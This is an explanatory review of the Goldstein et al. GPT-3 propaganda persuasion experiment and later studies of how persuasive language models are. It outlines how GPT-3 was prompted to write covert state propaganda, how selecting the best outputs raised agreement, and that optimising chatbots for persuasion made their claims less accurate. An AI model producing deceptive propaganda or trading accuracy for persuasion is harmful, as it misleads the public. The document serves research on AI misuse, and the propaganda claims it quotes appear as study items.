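# "How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?": the GPT-3 experiment of Goldstein and colleagues

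## The question and the design of the experiment

In December 2021, five researchers from Georgetown University and Stanford University ran a survey experiment to test whether a language model could write propaganda as persuasive as real propaganda. They showed US adults either articles from Iranian and Russian covert campaigns or articles on the same topics written by OpenAI's GPT-3, then asked how much they agreed with each article's main claim. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) reported in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* that the GPT-3 articles persuaded readers nearly as well as the originals.

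The paper came out in PNAS Nexus on 20 February 2024, more than two years after the fieldwork. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so the results are for a model that was already out of date when the paper appeared.

### Covert propaganda and the cost of writing it

Covert propaganda is persuasive material whose source, in this case a foreign state or its allies, is hidden from the reader. It is usually part of an influence operation, an organised and mostly deceptive effort to change what a target audience believes or does. Propagandists may publish it on websites that pose as independent news outlets or spread it through social media accounts with invented owners. Some campaigns promote the sponsoring state, while others try to weaken confidence in democratic institutions.

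Until recently, people had to write all of this propaganda themselves. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) report in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* that, at the height of the Russian effort around the 2016 US election, a team of 400 at the Internet Research Agency produced almost 1,000 pieces of content a week across 470 pages, accounts and groups. Researchers still argue about what the effort achieved. Foreign writers also had trouble passing for locals. To save work, operators pasted one message into many accounts or used simple rules to swap a few words, but anyone who saw several of the messages could spot the pattern.

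A language model could get round these difficulties, because it can produce many fluent versions of one story, each worded differently, at almost no cost. According to Williams and colleagues, *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a May 2021 report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, showed that models could write disinformation messages of moderate to high quality with little human help. It is less clear whether the labour of writing ever held propagandists back, a doubt the psychologist Tom Stafford raises in a newsletter review that shares the paper's title, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*

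### What earlier studies had measured

The best-known earlier experiments used GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, gave the model the first one or two sentences of a New York Times story about the US seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and let it write the rest. Readers then rated the credibility of either the real story or a synthetic one. They rated stories from the smallest of three model sizes much less credible than the original, but those from the two larger sizes about as credible.

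According to the paper's *Appendix* (2020), the team discarded stories with language errors, factual errors or a wandering subject, and kept the most convincing. One output from the North Korea prompt had drifted into a long passage about Easter cake. The result is therefore much stronger evidence of what a patient person could get from GPT-2 than of its typical output.

In these experiments, Kreps and colleagues also measured opinion, which later summaries tend to leave out. In a further test, they started from immigration stories by Fox News, the Huffington Post and the Associated Press, and afterwards asked readers about immigration policy. No version of the stories changed readers' attitudes, and the researchers concluded that sounding credible is different from persuading. But most Americans already hold a view on immigration, and the comparison texts were ordinary news stories rather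 than texts written for a covert campaign.

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, compared tweets written by GPT-3 with tweets written by people. Their paper appeared after Goldstein and colleagues' fieldwork in December 2021 but before Goldstein and colleagues published. In an online quiz, 697 people judged whether tweets on eleven subjects, including vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth, were true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written them. They correctly identified false tweets by people at a rate of 0.92 and false tweets by GPT-3 at 0.89, a real but small difference. They recognised accurate tweets by GPT-3 at a rate of 0.84, against 0.72 for accurate tweets by people. They did no better than chance at telling who had written a tweet.

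A reader can fail to notice that a tweet is false and forget it a minute later, so testing whether people spot falsehoods doesn't show whether the falsehoods change their minds. Goldstein and colleagues found that earlier research had not directly measured how persuasive AI-generated text is compared with text that real propagandists had circulated.

### How the researchers made the articles

Goldstein and colleagues began with six English-language articles, between 151 and 308 words long, which journalists or researchers had traced to covert and probably state-aligned campaigns from Iran or Russia. Steven Rosenfeld, who covered a webinar about the study for the Washington Monthly, describes some of them. One article claimed that Saudi Arabia would pay for Donald Trump's border wall. Another claimed that the president of Germany had said 80 percent of American drone attacks target civilians.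 An article on Syria said that a real US military strike was secretly aimed at controlling the country's oil-rich east.

Goldstein and colleagues chose articles over tweets because language models tend to get worse as a text gets longer, which made a whole article the harder test.

The team then needed GPT-3 to write on the same six topics. They used the davinci version, which continues a given text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word and adding it, and is not a chatbot. A user who wants a news article has to supply text that a news article would naturally follow. One way is few-shot prompting, in which the user puts several examples of the wanted kind of text into the prompt and the model produces another. For example, given three restaurant reviews and the name of a fourth restaurant, the model will usually produce a review of the fourth.

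Each prompt in the study combined a sentence or two from the original article, containing its main point, with three propaganda articles on unrelated topics. GPT-3 returned a headline and an article. In a September 2024 policy brief with the same title as the paper, Goldstein and colleagues explain that the three examples set the style and structure, while the excerpt set the substance.

GPT-3 gives a different text each time, so the researchers collected three outputs per topic, 18 in all. They discarded any output shorter than 686 characters or longer than 1,936 to keep the lengths close to those of the human-written articles. They applied no other filter, so even articles that missed the point stayed in. This is a much stricter test than using hand-picked outputs, as the GPT-2 experiments did, and the 18 articles fairly represent what a propagandist would get by publishing the model's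 output without reviewing it.

Stafford reprints one of the GPT-3 articles, on drones, and calls it grammatical but a bit clunky, which understates its problems. The headline repeats the 80 percent figure, presumably from the excerpt in the prompt, but the article credits a British journalism bureau with the research. It also gives death tolls of more than ten people a day, four a week and seven a month, which cannot all be true of the same attacks.

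The researchers also made a second set of articles with better prompts. The original propaganda contained typos and grammatical mistakes, perhaps because its writers were not native English speakers. To imitate a propagandist with good English, the team cleaned up the three example articles and replaced the excerpt with their own plain statement of the claim. GPT-3 then wrote three articles per topic, as before.

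### The six claims

To measure persuasion, the researchers boiled each original article down to a single sentence, its thesis statement. In substance the six were:

| Topic | Claim that respondents rated |
|---|---|
| Drones | Most US drone strikes in the Middle East have targeted civilians, not terrorists |
| Iran | US sanctions on Iran and Russia have helped Washington control European businesses and governments |
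| Syria, chemical weapons | The United States faked reports of a Syrian chemical attack to justify striking an air base |
| Syria, medicine | Syria is short of medical supplies because of Western sanctions |
| Syria, oil | The aim of US attacks in Syria was to take over a region rich in oil |
| Wall | Saudi Arabia pledged to help pay for the wall on the US border with Mexico |

Goldstein and colleagues say that several of these claims are false or debatable, but do not say which are which. Someone persuaded that Saudi Arabia promised money for the wall has come to believe something false. The claim about medical supplies is harder to classify, and a person can accept it without having been fooled. The results measure movement towards the propagandist's position, whether or not that position is true.

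Some of the articles made several points, so the researchers had to judge which was the main one when they wrote the thesis statements. GPT-3 received that point in its prompt, and respondents then rated the same point. If the researchers misread an original, the GPT-3 versions would support the rated claim more directly than the original did, and would look more persuasive for that reason alone. As a check that did not depend on the thesis statements, they also asked respondents whether each article seemed trustworthy, whether its purpose was to report facts or to convince, whether it was well written, and whether the author's first language was English.

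### The survey

The survey company Lucid recruited respondents by quota sampling, filling set shares of demographic and regional groups so that the sample resembled the US adult population on those traits. To screen out careless respondents, the researchers turned away anyone who failed attention checks at the start and dropped anyone who finished in under three minutes, which left 8,221 people. They had set both rules in a preregistration, a plan that researchers file before collecting data so that they cannot later pick the analysis that suits them. Stafford notes that they also recorded where they departed from the plan and shared the articles, data and code.

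Each respondent first rated the thesis statements for four of the six topics without reading anything about them, and these ratings served as the control. The respondent then read one article on each of the two remaining topics, one about Syria and one about something else, and rated those two statements. Everyone was therefore a control on some topics and a reader on others, although *The Disinformation Machine* (2024), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, mistakenly describes three separate groups of people.

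Dana, an imaginary respondent, draws Syrian oil and the border wall as her reading topics, so she first rates her agreement with the other four statements. She neither agrees nor disagrees about drones, disagrees about sanctions on Iran and Russia, strongly disagrees that the United States faked the chemical weapons reports, and agrees about medical supplies. She then reads a GPT-3 article about Syrian oil and agrees with its claim, and reads an article about the wall and neither agrees nor disagrees with its claim.

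The researchers don't know what Dana thought about Syrian oil before she read about it. They compare the answers of everyone who read about the topic, including her, with those of people who rated the same statement without having read anything. Because the articles were assigned at random, the two groups should be alike on average, and a gap between their answers should come from the reading. It is less clear what the gap means, because the control group read nothing and Stafford suspects that some readers simply agreed with what they had just been told. If the topics were evenly distributed, each statement received about 5,500 ratings from people who had not read about it and about 2,700 from people who had, with the readers divided among the original and the various GPT-3 articles.

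Goldstein and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. Percent agreement is the share of respondents who agree or strongly agree. Scaled agreement is the average on a five-point scale that runs from 0 for "strongly disagree" through 25, 50 and 75 to 100 for "strongly agree". One of Dana's four control answers counts as agreement, and her scaled average is 37.5 (the mean of 50, 25, 0 and 75). If the wall article moved a reader from "disagree" to "neither", that reader's scaled score would rise by 25 points, but percent agreement would not change. The paper focuses on percent agreement and reports similar overall patterns on both measures.

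The researchers calculated overall figures by running a regression with a separate term for every topic and every article, then averaging the results with equal weights. Each topic counts for one sixth, and each of the 18 GPT-3 articles from the unedited prompts counts for one eighteenth, regardless of how many people read it. If the three GPT-3 articles on one topic had agreement rates of 50, 50 and 20 percent, the figure for that topic would be 40 percent, ten points lower than without the weak article. The overall GPT-3 figure therefore measures how persuasive the articles were on average, including the weak ones. Each respondent gave six answers, which are likely to resemble one another, so the researchers treated those answers as a cluster rather than as six independent observations when calculating the margins of error.

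### Ethics review and debriefing

The study deliberately exposed thousands of people to false claims and tested a technique that propagandists might copy. Stanford's Institutional Review Board examined the risks to respondents, all of whom gave informed consent. A separate ethics board for AI research considered the risks to society. *Ten simple rules for building and maintaining a responsible data science workflow* describes a panel that the Institute for Human-Centered AI had piloted for its grant applicants. This was probably the same board, since the institute paid for part of the study with a seed grant, as Stanford HAI's *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024) discloses. Goldstein and colleagues addressed the danger of giving propagandists ideas by arguing that propagandists take up new technology quickly and very likely already knew what language models could do.

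At the end of the survey, the researchers told respondents that the articles came from propaganda sources and might contain false information. This protected the respondents, but it meant that a follow-up survey of the same people a month later would have measured the effects of the correction along with those of the propaganda.

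## What the experiment found, and two objections to it

Among respondents who had read nothing about a topic, 24.4 percent agreed with its thesis statement. The figure was 47.4 percent among those who had read the original propaganda and 43.5 percent among those who had read a GPT-3 article from an unedited prompt. Goldstein and colleagues then estimated how much more persuasive GPT-3's articles would be with some human help. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their percentages by subtraction and division.

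| What respondents had read | Percent agreement | Rise over control (points) | Share of the original's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 24.4 | – | – |
| Original propaganda | 47.4 | 23.0 | 100% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5 | 19.1 | 83% |
| GPT-3, without the 2 articles that missed the claim | 45.6 | 21.2 | 92% |
| GPT-3 with edited prompts, all articles | 46.4 | 22.0 | 96% |
| GPT-3 with edited prompts, best of three on each topic | 52.7 | 28.3 | 123% |

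The original articles nearly doubled agreement, and articles that GPT-3 wrote without human help raised it about five sixths as much. The 3.9-point gap is small but statistically significant, meaning that a gap that large would seldom occur by chance if the two kinds of article were equally persuasive.

Most of the 18 GPT-3 articles did about as well as the original on the same topic. One of the three articles about Syrian oil and two of the three about the border wall did significantly worse on both percent agreement and scaled agreement. Because every article counts equally in the average, these and a few other weak ones account for GPT-3's lower score.

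The researchers split the sample by demographic traits, party, ideology, news consumption and time spent on social media, and found no substantial differences in the effects between groups. They conclude that AI-generated propaganda could appeal to a wide range of people. The choice of topics may have contributed to this result, since Democrats and Republicans have little reason to disagree about a claim such as one on medical supplies in Syria.

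Respondents also rated the GPT-3 articles at least as highly as the originals for trustworthiness, seeming to report facts, quality of writing and sounding like a native English speaker's work. Goldstein and colleagues admit that the originals were a low standard to match. Only 38.7 percent of readers found them trustworthy and 52.4 percent thought them well written. Since 47.4 percent agreed with the claims in the originals, at least 8.7 percent must have agreed without calling the article trustworthy, so agreement did not depend entirely on trust. Some of these readers presumably held the view already.

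### Two kinds of curation

The researchers tried two ways of selecting among GPT-3's outputs, which have very different implications.

A person read all 18 articles that GPT-3 wrote from the unedited prompts and checked whether the headline or the text made the claim in the thesis statement. Two articles did not, and dropping them raised agreement with the thesis from 43.5 to 45.6 percent. Agreement for those two must have averaged about 27 percent, which is about 19 points below the others and hardly better than with no article at all. Any propagandist who can read English could do this check in a few minutes, without knowing how an audience would respond.

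In the other, the researchers kept whichever of the three articles on each topic had produced the most agreement among respondents, then averaged agreement across those six articles. With the edited prompts, the average was 52.7 percent. A propagandist could not copy this method by reading the drafts, because it requires data from an audience.

Accounts of the study have tended to merge the two. In Stanford HAI's article, Michael Tomz, a co-author of the paper, describes editing the prompts and discarding articles that failed to make the intended point, and the article credits these steps with the rise to nearly 53 percent. Vice's *AI-Generated Propaganda Is Just as Persuasive as the Real Thing* attributes GPT-3's higher score than the originals to better prompts and doesn't mention the selection of the best performers. But better prompts alone brought agreement to 46.4 percent, one point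 below the originals, and GPT-3 beat the originals only when the researchers also selected the best performers by score.

The 46.4 percent is arguably the more useful figure for judging the threat. It covers every article the edited prompts produced, including weak ones, and people only had to tidy three examples and write one plain sentence per topic.

Goldstein and colleagues describe both this result and the 45.6 percent as showing that GPT-3 was "as persuasive as the original propaganda", because neither differed from 47.4 percent by a statistically significant amount. That wording is too strong. The lack of a significant difference means only that the data don't rule out a difference of zero, and the same data may not rule out a fairly large difference either.

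By a rough calculation, the measured gap of 1.8 points between the originals and the 16 on-message GPT-3 articles has a 95 percent margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. This assumes that each of the study's 42 articles (six originals and 36 by GPT-3) had the same number of readers, about 390. The result would then be compatible with anything from a 0.6-point lead for GPT-3 to a 4.2-point lead for the originals, which is larger than the 3.9-point gap the researchers started with.

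To show that the two were equal for practical purposes, the researchers would have needed to set in advance the largest difference they considered negligible, perhaps 2 points, and then show that the whole range fell within it. In their later policy brief, Goldstein and colleagues attributed the original gap to the two articles that missed the claim. But removing those articles closed only 2.1 of the 3.9 points, a little over half.

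### Choosing winners by their scores

In a newsletter review, Tom Stafford gives the study a "gold star" for rigour and is 90 percent sure that a replication would get the same results, but doubts that it shows real persuasion. Stafford also rejects the 52.7 percent outright, arguing that if researchers test several articles and discard those with lower scores, the average of the rest has to go up, so comparing it with the originals is meaningless.

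Part of the increase is an illusion, which economists call the winner's curse. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey explain in *Inference on Winners* (2024) that people are more likely to choose an option when they have overestimated it. Suppose that three articles about the border wall are equally persuasive and that each would convince 46 percent of the population. Each article is tested on a different sample of readers, and by chance one sample will contain a few more people who were inclined to agree, so the articles might score 44, 46 and 49 percent. Anyone who keeps the top article and reports its score will report 49 percent, although it would probably score about 46 with new readers.

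If the three articles have the same true score and their measured scores follow a bell curve, the highest will be on average 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, standard errors above the true score. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's score and the true one. With 390 readers per article it is about 2.5 points, so choosing the highest-scoring article would add about 2.1 points by chance. Averaging over six topics doesn't remove this error, because the choice pushes the score upwards on every topic.

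Selection raised agreement by 6.3 points, from 46.4 to 52.7 percent. That is about three times the 2.1 points expected from luck if the articles were equally good. So some articles were probably more persuasive than others, and Stafford goes too far in saying that the result means nothing. Subtracting the 2.1 points would leave the best articles at 50.6 percent, about 3 points ahead of the originals. That lead is close to the margin of error, and the estimate assumes that each article had the same number of readers.

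Even after a correction for luck, the comparison would be unfair. For each topic, the researchers counted the best of three GPT-3 articles but had only one article by the propagandists, which counted whatever its score. If an Iranian or Russian team had written three versions of each article and the researchers had kept the best, the originals' score would have risen too. The 52.7 percent figure is therefore poor evidence that GPT-3 writes better propaganda than people do.

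Goldstein and colleagues were making a more practical point. GPT-3 can produce extra versions for almost nothing, and they suggest that propagandists could pick the best ones themselves or crowdsource the job. Ordinary political campaigns already do something similar. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 US campaign organisations tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. The researchers found that, after allowing for chance, the advertisements' effects varied by about half the size of the average effect, so it was common for one to be 50 percent more persuasive than average. Campaigns can therefore gain a good deal by testing their messages.

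Hewitt and colleagues also found that features popularly thought to make an advertisement work, such as a negative tone or an appeal to emotion, did little to predict which ones would persuade. If the same is true of propaganda articles, an operator could spot an off-message draft by reading it but would need an audience test to find the most persuasive one. At 390 readers per article, testing three versions on each of six topics would take about 7,000 readings. A well-funded election campaign can easily pay for that, but it is less clear whether a covert operation would bother.

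The study's data and code are public, so anyone could check how much of the 6.3-point gain is real without a new survey. They would randomly split the respondents into two halves, use the first half to find the highest-scoring article on each topic, and then calculate how many people in the second half agreed after reading those six articles. Chance high scores in the first half don't affect the second, so the second half's scores are free of the winner's curse. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results, which is called cross-fitting, uses everyone's answers.

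In simulations by Berman, Zhang and Zhao (*Valuing Winners*, 2026), cross-fitting gave the least biased results when the options were similar, and the uncorrected score did best when they were very different. By their standard, two articles whose agreement rates differ by 10 points are similar, so the correction is appropriate here. If the best articles still scored around 51 percent after the correction, the case for crowdsourced selection would be strong. A score near 46 percent would mean that the researchers had mostly picked articles that did well by chance. The corrected estimate would be slightly too low, because a choice based on half the readers will miss the best article more often.

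### A control group that read nothing

Stafford's other objection applies to every row of the table. Respondents gave their control answers without reading anything, but rated the other claims right after reading an article that made them. Stafford imagines a reader with little interest in the subject who agrees that a claim may be true simply because they have just read it.

This could mean several things. Dana, the imaginary respondent who agreed with the claim about Syrian oil after reading a GPT-3 article, may have found the article convincing. She may have guessed that the researchers wanted her to agree and done so to please them, which is a demand effect. Or she may have had no opinion about Syrian oil and accepted the only information she had, which Stafford considers entirely reasonable.

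The evidence suggests that demand effects are small in online surveys. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random subset what the researchers expected to find. Those people did not show larger effects, as they should have if respondents like to please researchers. Some respondents were offered a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus increased the effect by 14 points in one experiment and about 5 in another. It made no detectable difference in samples from a commercial survey company, the kind of source that Goldstein and colleagues used.

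Some respondents may work out a study's purpose even without a hint. Mummolo and Peterson estimated that, on pessimistic assumptions, they could inflate a typical effect by 2 to 3 points. Subtracting 3 points from the effect of the original propaganda would leave 20.

Later studies point the same way:

- De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately encouraged people to give particular answers in 11 standard tasks, to see how far demand could move the results. Their bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which would be about 6 points on percent agreement.
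- Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, asked whether an ill-intentioned researcher could use demand to manipulate the findings of four classic experiments. They found no case in which demand removed or reversed an effect.
- Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) told participants the hypothesis in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*. The participants' beliefs about the purpose of the study changed, but their behaviour, judgments and attitudes did not.

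De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, reviewed this work and concluded that the potential impact is limited.

A less reassuring explanation for these results is that respondents may be reading too little to play along with researchers. A 2019 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention*, raises this possibility. Mummolo and Peterson also found that many people could not pick out the hypothesis minutes after reading it. In Goldstein and colleagues' study, though, inattention would make the effects look too small. People who skip an article should answer much as the control group does, so the effect on those who did read it would be larger than 23 points.

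None of this research addresses the case in which Dana simply believed the article. She is not trying to please anyone, and telling her the hypothesis would not change her answer. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, attributes the rise from 24 to 47 percent to exposure to the message. That is correct, but exposure includes both learning that someone has made a claim and reading the article's support for it.

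A different control condition could separate them. In a persuasion experiment with 7,996 readers, *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) used a control text on an unrelated subject, such as coral reefs or lighthouses. Everyone then reads something, which makes the conditions more alike, but someone who reads about lighthouses still hasn't heard the claim. One neutral sentence saying that some reports make the claim would be a better control for Stafford's purposes. If 40 percent agreed after reading it, the original articles' argument and detail would have added only 7 points.

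The objection affects the comparison between human and GPT-3 text less than it affects the size of the effects, because both groups of readers met the claim in an article. If merely hearing the claim adds 10 points to agreement in both groups, the original text accounts for 13.0 points rather than 23.0, and GPT-3's text for 9.1 rather than 19.1. The gap stays at 3.9 points, but GPT-3's effect falls from 83 to 70 percent of the original's. If hearing the claim adds 15 points, it falls to 51 percent. It is therefore safer to say that GPT-3 came within 4 points of real propaganda than that it was five sixths as persuasive.

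The problem may also affect the two kinds of text unequally. GPT-3's prompts contained the claim that respondents later rated, so its articles may have stated the claim more plainly than the originals did. That would make it easier for readers who simply repeat what they have been told to agree with the claim. The high ratings for credibility and style make it less likely that this advantage explains GPT-3's whole score, but they don't show how large the advantage was.

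### Claims on which few people have firm views

Josh Goldstein, the paper's first author, cautions in Stanford HAI's article that the study dealt with foreign policy issues on which people may know little and have not made up their minds. He expects AI-generated propaganda to have less effect on, for example, which candidate a voter prefers in a two-party election.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) used policy proposals on which people have weak prior views, because persuasion is easier to detect there than on polarised issues. Evidence on more polarised topics fits Goldstein's expectation. The immigration stories that Kreps and colleagues generated with GPT-2 did not change readers' policy views, and the average advertisement in Hewitt and colleagues' archive moved vote choice by between 0.8 and 2.3 points, depending on the election. These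 studies also used different texts and questions, so the gap between their results and Goldstein's 23 points cannot be attributed to the topics alone, but it is a strong reason not to apply the 23-point figure to elections.

Tomz replies in the same article that small margins often decide elections, so even a small effect could matter. Foreign propagandists may also have good reason to prefer obscure subjects. Four of the six claims in the study concern Syria or sanctions, and the campaigns chose those subjects themselves.

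## Later experiments with other messages and newer models

Goldstein and colleagues expected their estimates to be a lower bound on how persuasive language models could be, because the models were improving quickly. Later experiments only partly support this. Newer models stay on message more reliably than GPT-3 did, but a single text from a very large model is only slightly more persuasive than one from a much smaller model. The clearest gains have come from conversations, where a model can respond to the reader's views.

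### Single messages

Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* describes an early follow-up by Hui Bai, Robb Willer and colleagues. In late 2022, they asked 4,829 Americans how much they supported a policy before and after reading a short text. Some read a message written by GPT-3, the slightly newer GPT-3.5 or a member of the public, while a control group read neutral text on another subject. The policies ranged from a public smoking ban to a ban on assault weapons. The AI messages moved support by about 2 to 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, roughly as much as the human-written ones.

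Experts are a more demanding benchmark than lay writers. A later experiment with 4,955 people compared GPT-4 with experts in political communication. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) cite it in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* as a sign that models may be able to match experts too.

Their own experiment is the most direct test of whether bigger models persuade better. They took 22 open models, from 70 million to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and gave them all the same extra training in following instructions. They also included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two leading commercial models at the time. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten policy positions, such as abolishing the electoral college or requiring Medicaid recipients to work. In April and May 2024,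 25,982 US adults read one message or none, then answered four questions about the policy.

A message from a model of average size moved attitudes by 5.77 points. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than the human-written ones, which the researchers had picked for being persuasive in an earlier study. A model with only 7 billion parameters was not significantly less persuasive than the two commercial models.

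Larger models were more persuasive, but with diminishing returns. The effect grew by about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameter count (1.26 points per unit of its natural logarithm). A curve that flattens sooner fitted the data slightly better. It predicts a gain of less than 1 point from a model ten times larger than the biggest in the study (assumed to have 300 billion parameters) and 1.25 points from one a hundred times larger. A power law, which flattens more slowly, would allow gains of perhaps 5 points, and its prediction error was not much worse (1.51 against 1.40). The evidence for diminishing returns among the models tested is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a limit on how persuasive future models can be.

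Much of the larger models' advantage may come from doing what the prompt asks. The researchers scored each message on whether it was in readable English, kept to the topic and argued for the requested side. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 had no persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for this score, model size no longer made a significant difference. They advise treating this explanation with caution, since some other quality that improves along with the score could be responsible.

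The GPT-3 results fit the same pattern. Dropping the two GPT-3 articles that missed the claim raised agreement by about 2 points. It is reasonable to guess that a more reliable model would have added about as much in the same experiment without anyone checking its output. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect scores for staying coherent and on message, so later models cannot become more persuasive by improving on this.

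Newer models may still be more persuasive than people who write badly. A June 2026 experiment in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* compared paragraphs that people had written about their political opinions with versions that AI wrote from the same people's bullet points. The writers could edit the AI versions but seldom did. The AI versions shifted readers' opinions by 1.41 points more on a 0–100 scale than the writers' own paragraphs did.

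The average combines two groups that the researchers had chosen, the 200 pairs in which AI most changed how readers saw the writer and the 200 in which it changed this least. The AI advantage was 2.87 points in the first group, and there was no significant advantage in the second. AI generally made the most difference to weak writing, so it probably helped most where the human text was poor. The propagandists in the GPT-3 study, whose English contained mistakes, may have been the kind of writers who would benefit. But the people in this experiment were explaining their opinions, not trying to persuade anyone, which makes them an easier benchmark.

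Telling readers that AI wrote a message doesn't seem to make it much less persuasive either, according to *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. A label that names a foreign government might have a different effect.

### Comparing 6 points with 23

The later experiments measured different things from the propaganda study, so their smaller effects do not show that newer models are less persuasive. Those effects were 2 to 6 points, compared with a rise of 19 to 23 points in the propaganda study.

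| Experiment | What people rated | Measure | Control group | Effect of AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues | Claims about foreign affairs | Share who agree | Read nothing on the topic | 19.1 points |
| Bai and colleagues | US policies | Average on a 0–100 scale | Read neutral text | 2 to 4 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | US policies | Average of four questions | Read nothing | 5.8 points |

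The choice of measure alone can make a large difference. If 23 out of every 100 readers move from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree", percent agreement rises by 23 points. On the five-point scale, converted to run from 0 to 100, each of those readers has moved 25 points, so the average across all readers rises by only 5.75. This example does not estimate the average shift in the propaganda study, because the readers there will not all have moved by exactly one step.

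The topics also differ. Few people have firm views on the claims in the propaganda study, but most Americans have already heard the arguments about policies such as abolishing the electoral college.

Differences between control groups explain less of the gap. The control groups in the propaganda study and the experiment with 24 models read nothing, so both studies may count some readers as persuaded who only repeated what they had read. Bai and colleagues gave their control group a neutral text and asked participants for their views beforehand. People may be reluctant to change an opinion they stated minutes earlier, which would make the effects smaller.

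Comparing AI with human writers within each experiment is a fairer test of the lower-bound prediction. None of these later experiments gave a newer model the six claims from the propaganda study. *Generative propaganda* comes closest, with a survey that used articles from DC Weekly, a website in a state-backed campaign.

### AI and human writers across studies

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders. These came from seven studies, including the GPT-3 propaganda study, with 17,422 participants in total. They put the results on a common scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers), with a slight correction for small samples. A positive g means AI was more persuasive.

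On average, AI and human persuaders did about equally well. The overall g was 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If people's answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, this would be a difference of half a point.

The agreement rates in the propaganda study give a g of about −0.08, which is the 3.9-point gap in favour of the originals divided by a standard deviation of about 50 points. The standard deviation is for answers counted only as agreement or not. Hölbling and colleagues used scaled agreement, so their value will differ somewhat. Either way, GPT-3's deficit was small by the standards of this literature.

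The 12 results behind the average of 0.02 vary widely, and about 76 percent of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. This isn't surprising, since the comparisons include vaccination messages, political debates and a quiz in which Claude tried to influence people's answers, and the human competitors varied just as much.

When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in order of year, the estimate began slightly below zero in 2021 and 2022 and rose to about zero with the studies from 2024 and 2025. The lower-bound prediction implies such a rise. But the later studies also used conversation more often, which the researchers think may explain the trend. With only 12 results, they could not reliably separate the effects of model, format and subject. In their combined analysis, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 even came out as more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard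 to believe.

Huang and Wang, in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, also found no overall difference in persuasiveness, across 121 experiments with 53,977 people. Their analysis covers how people respond to AI communicators in general, such as virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors, so it is less relevant to a text whose author is hidden.

### Conversation

Unlike a propaganda article, a chatbot can answer a particular reader's objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, measured how much this matters in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants talked with a model for nine minutes on average, though some read a 200-word message instead.

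Conversation was 2.94 points (41 percent) more persuasive than a static message with GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52 percent) more persuasive with GPT-4.5. The static messages therefore had effects of about 7.2 points with GPT-4o and 6.9 points with GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 was no better at writing them, although its training compute is estimated at more than five times GPT-4o's. This is consistent with the diminishing returns in the experiment with 24 models.

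Training methods mattered more than model size. Across all the models, ten times as much computing power was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, similar in size but released about seven months apart, differed by about twice that much, presumably because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training.

The researchers also trained a separate model to predict how much each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive on average, but added only about 0.6 points to commercial models. It brought an open model with only 8 billion parameters to the level of the older GPT-4o. The method is an automated version of choosing the best of three GPT-3 articles, without testing every draft on an audience. It required data from more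 than 56,000 conversations.

Telling the models to use facts and evidence made them 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which probably wouldn't deter a propagandist. Goldstein and colleagues were therefore right that GPT-3's performance was not the limit, although model size seems to matter less than training, prompting and conversation.

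A month after talking with GPT-4o, people also retained between 36 and 42 percent of the original change. The propaganda study could not measure how long its effects lasted, because it ended with a debriefing. If the effect of its articles faded at the same rate, a rise of 23 points would shrink to between 8 and 10 points in a month. However, a short article may well be easier to forget than a nine-minute conversation.

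Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertising. In August 2025, they asked some people to chat with one of four models about whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. Others watched a video of 30 to 60 seconds in which a person argued in favour, and a placebo group watched a video unrelated to politics. The chatbots raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the video by 13.5.

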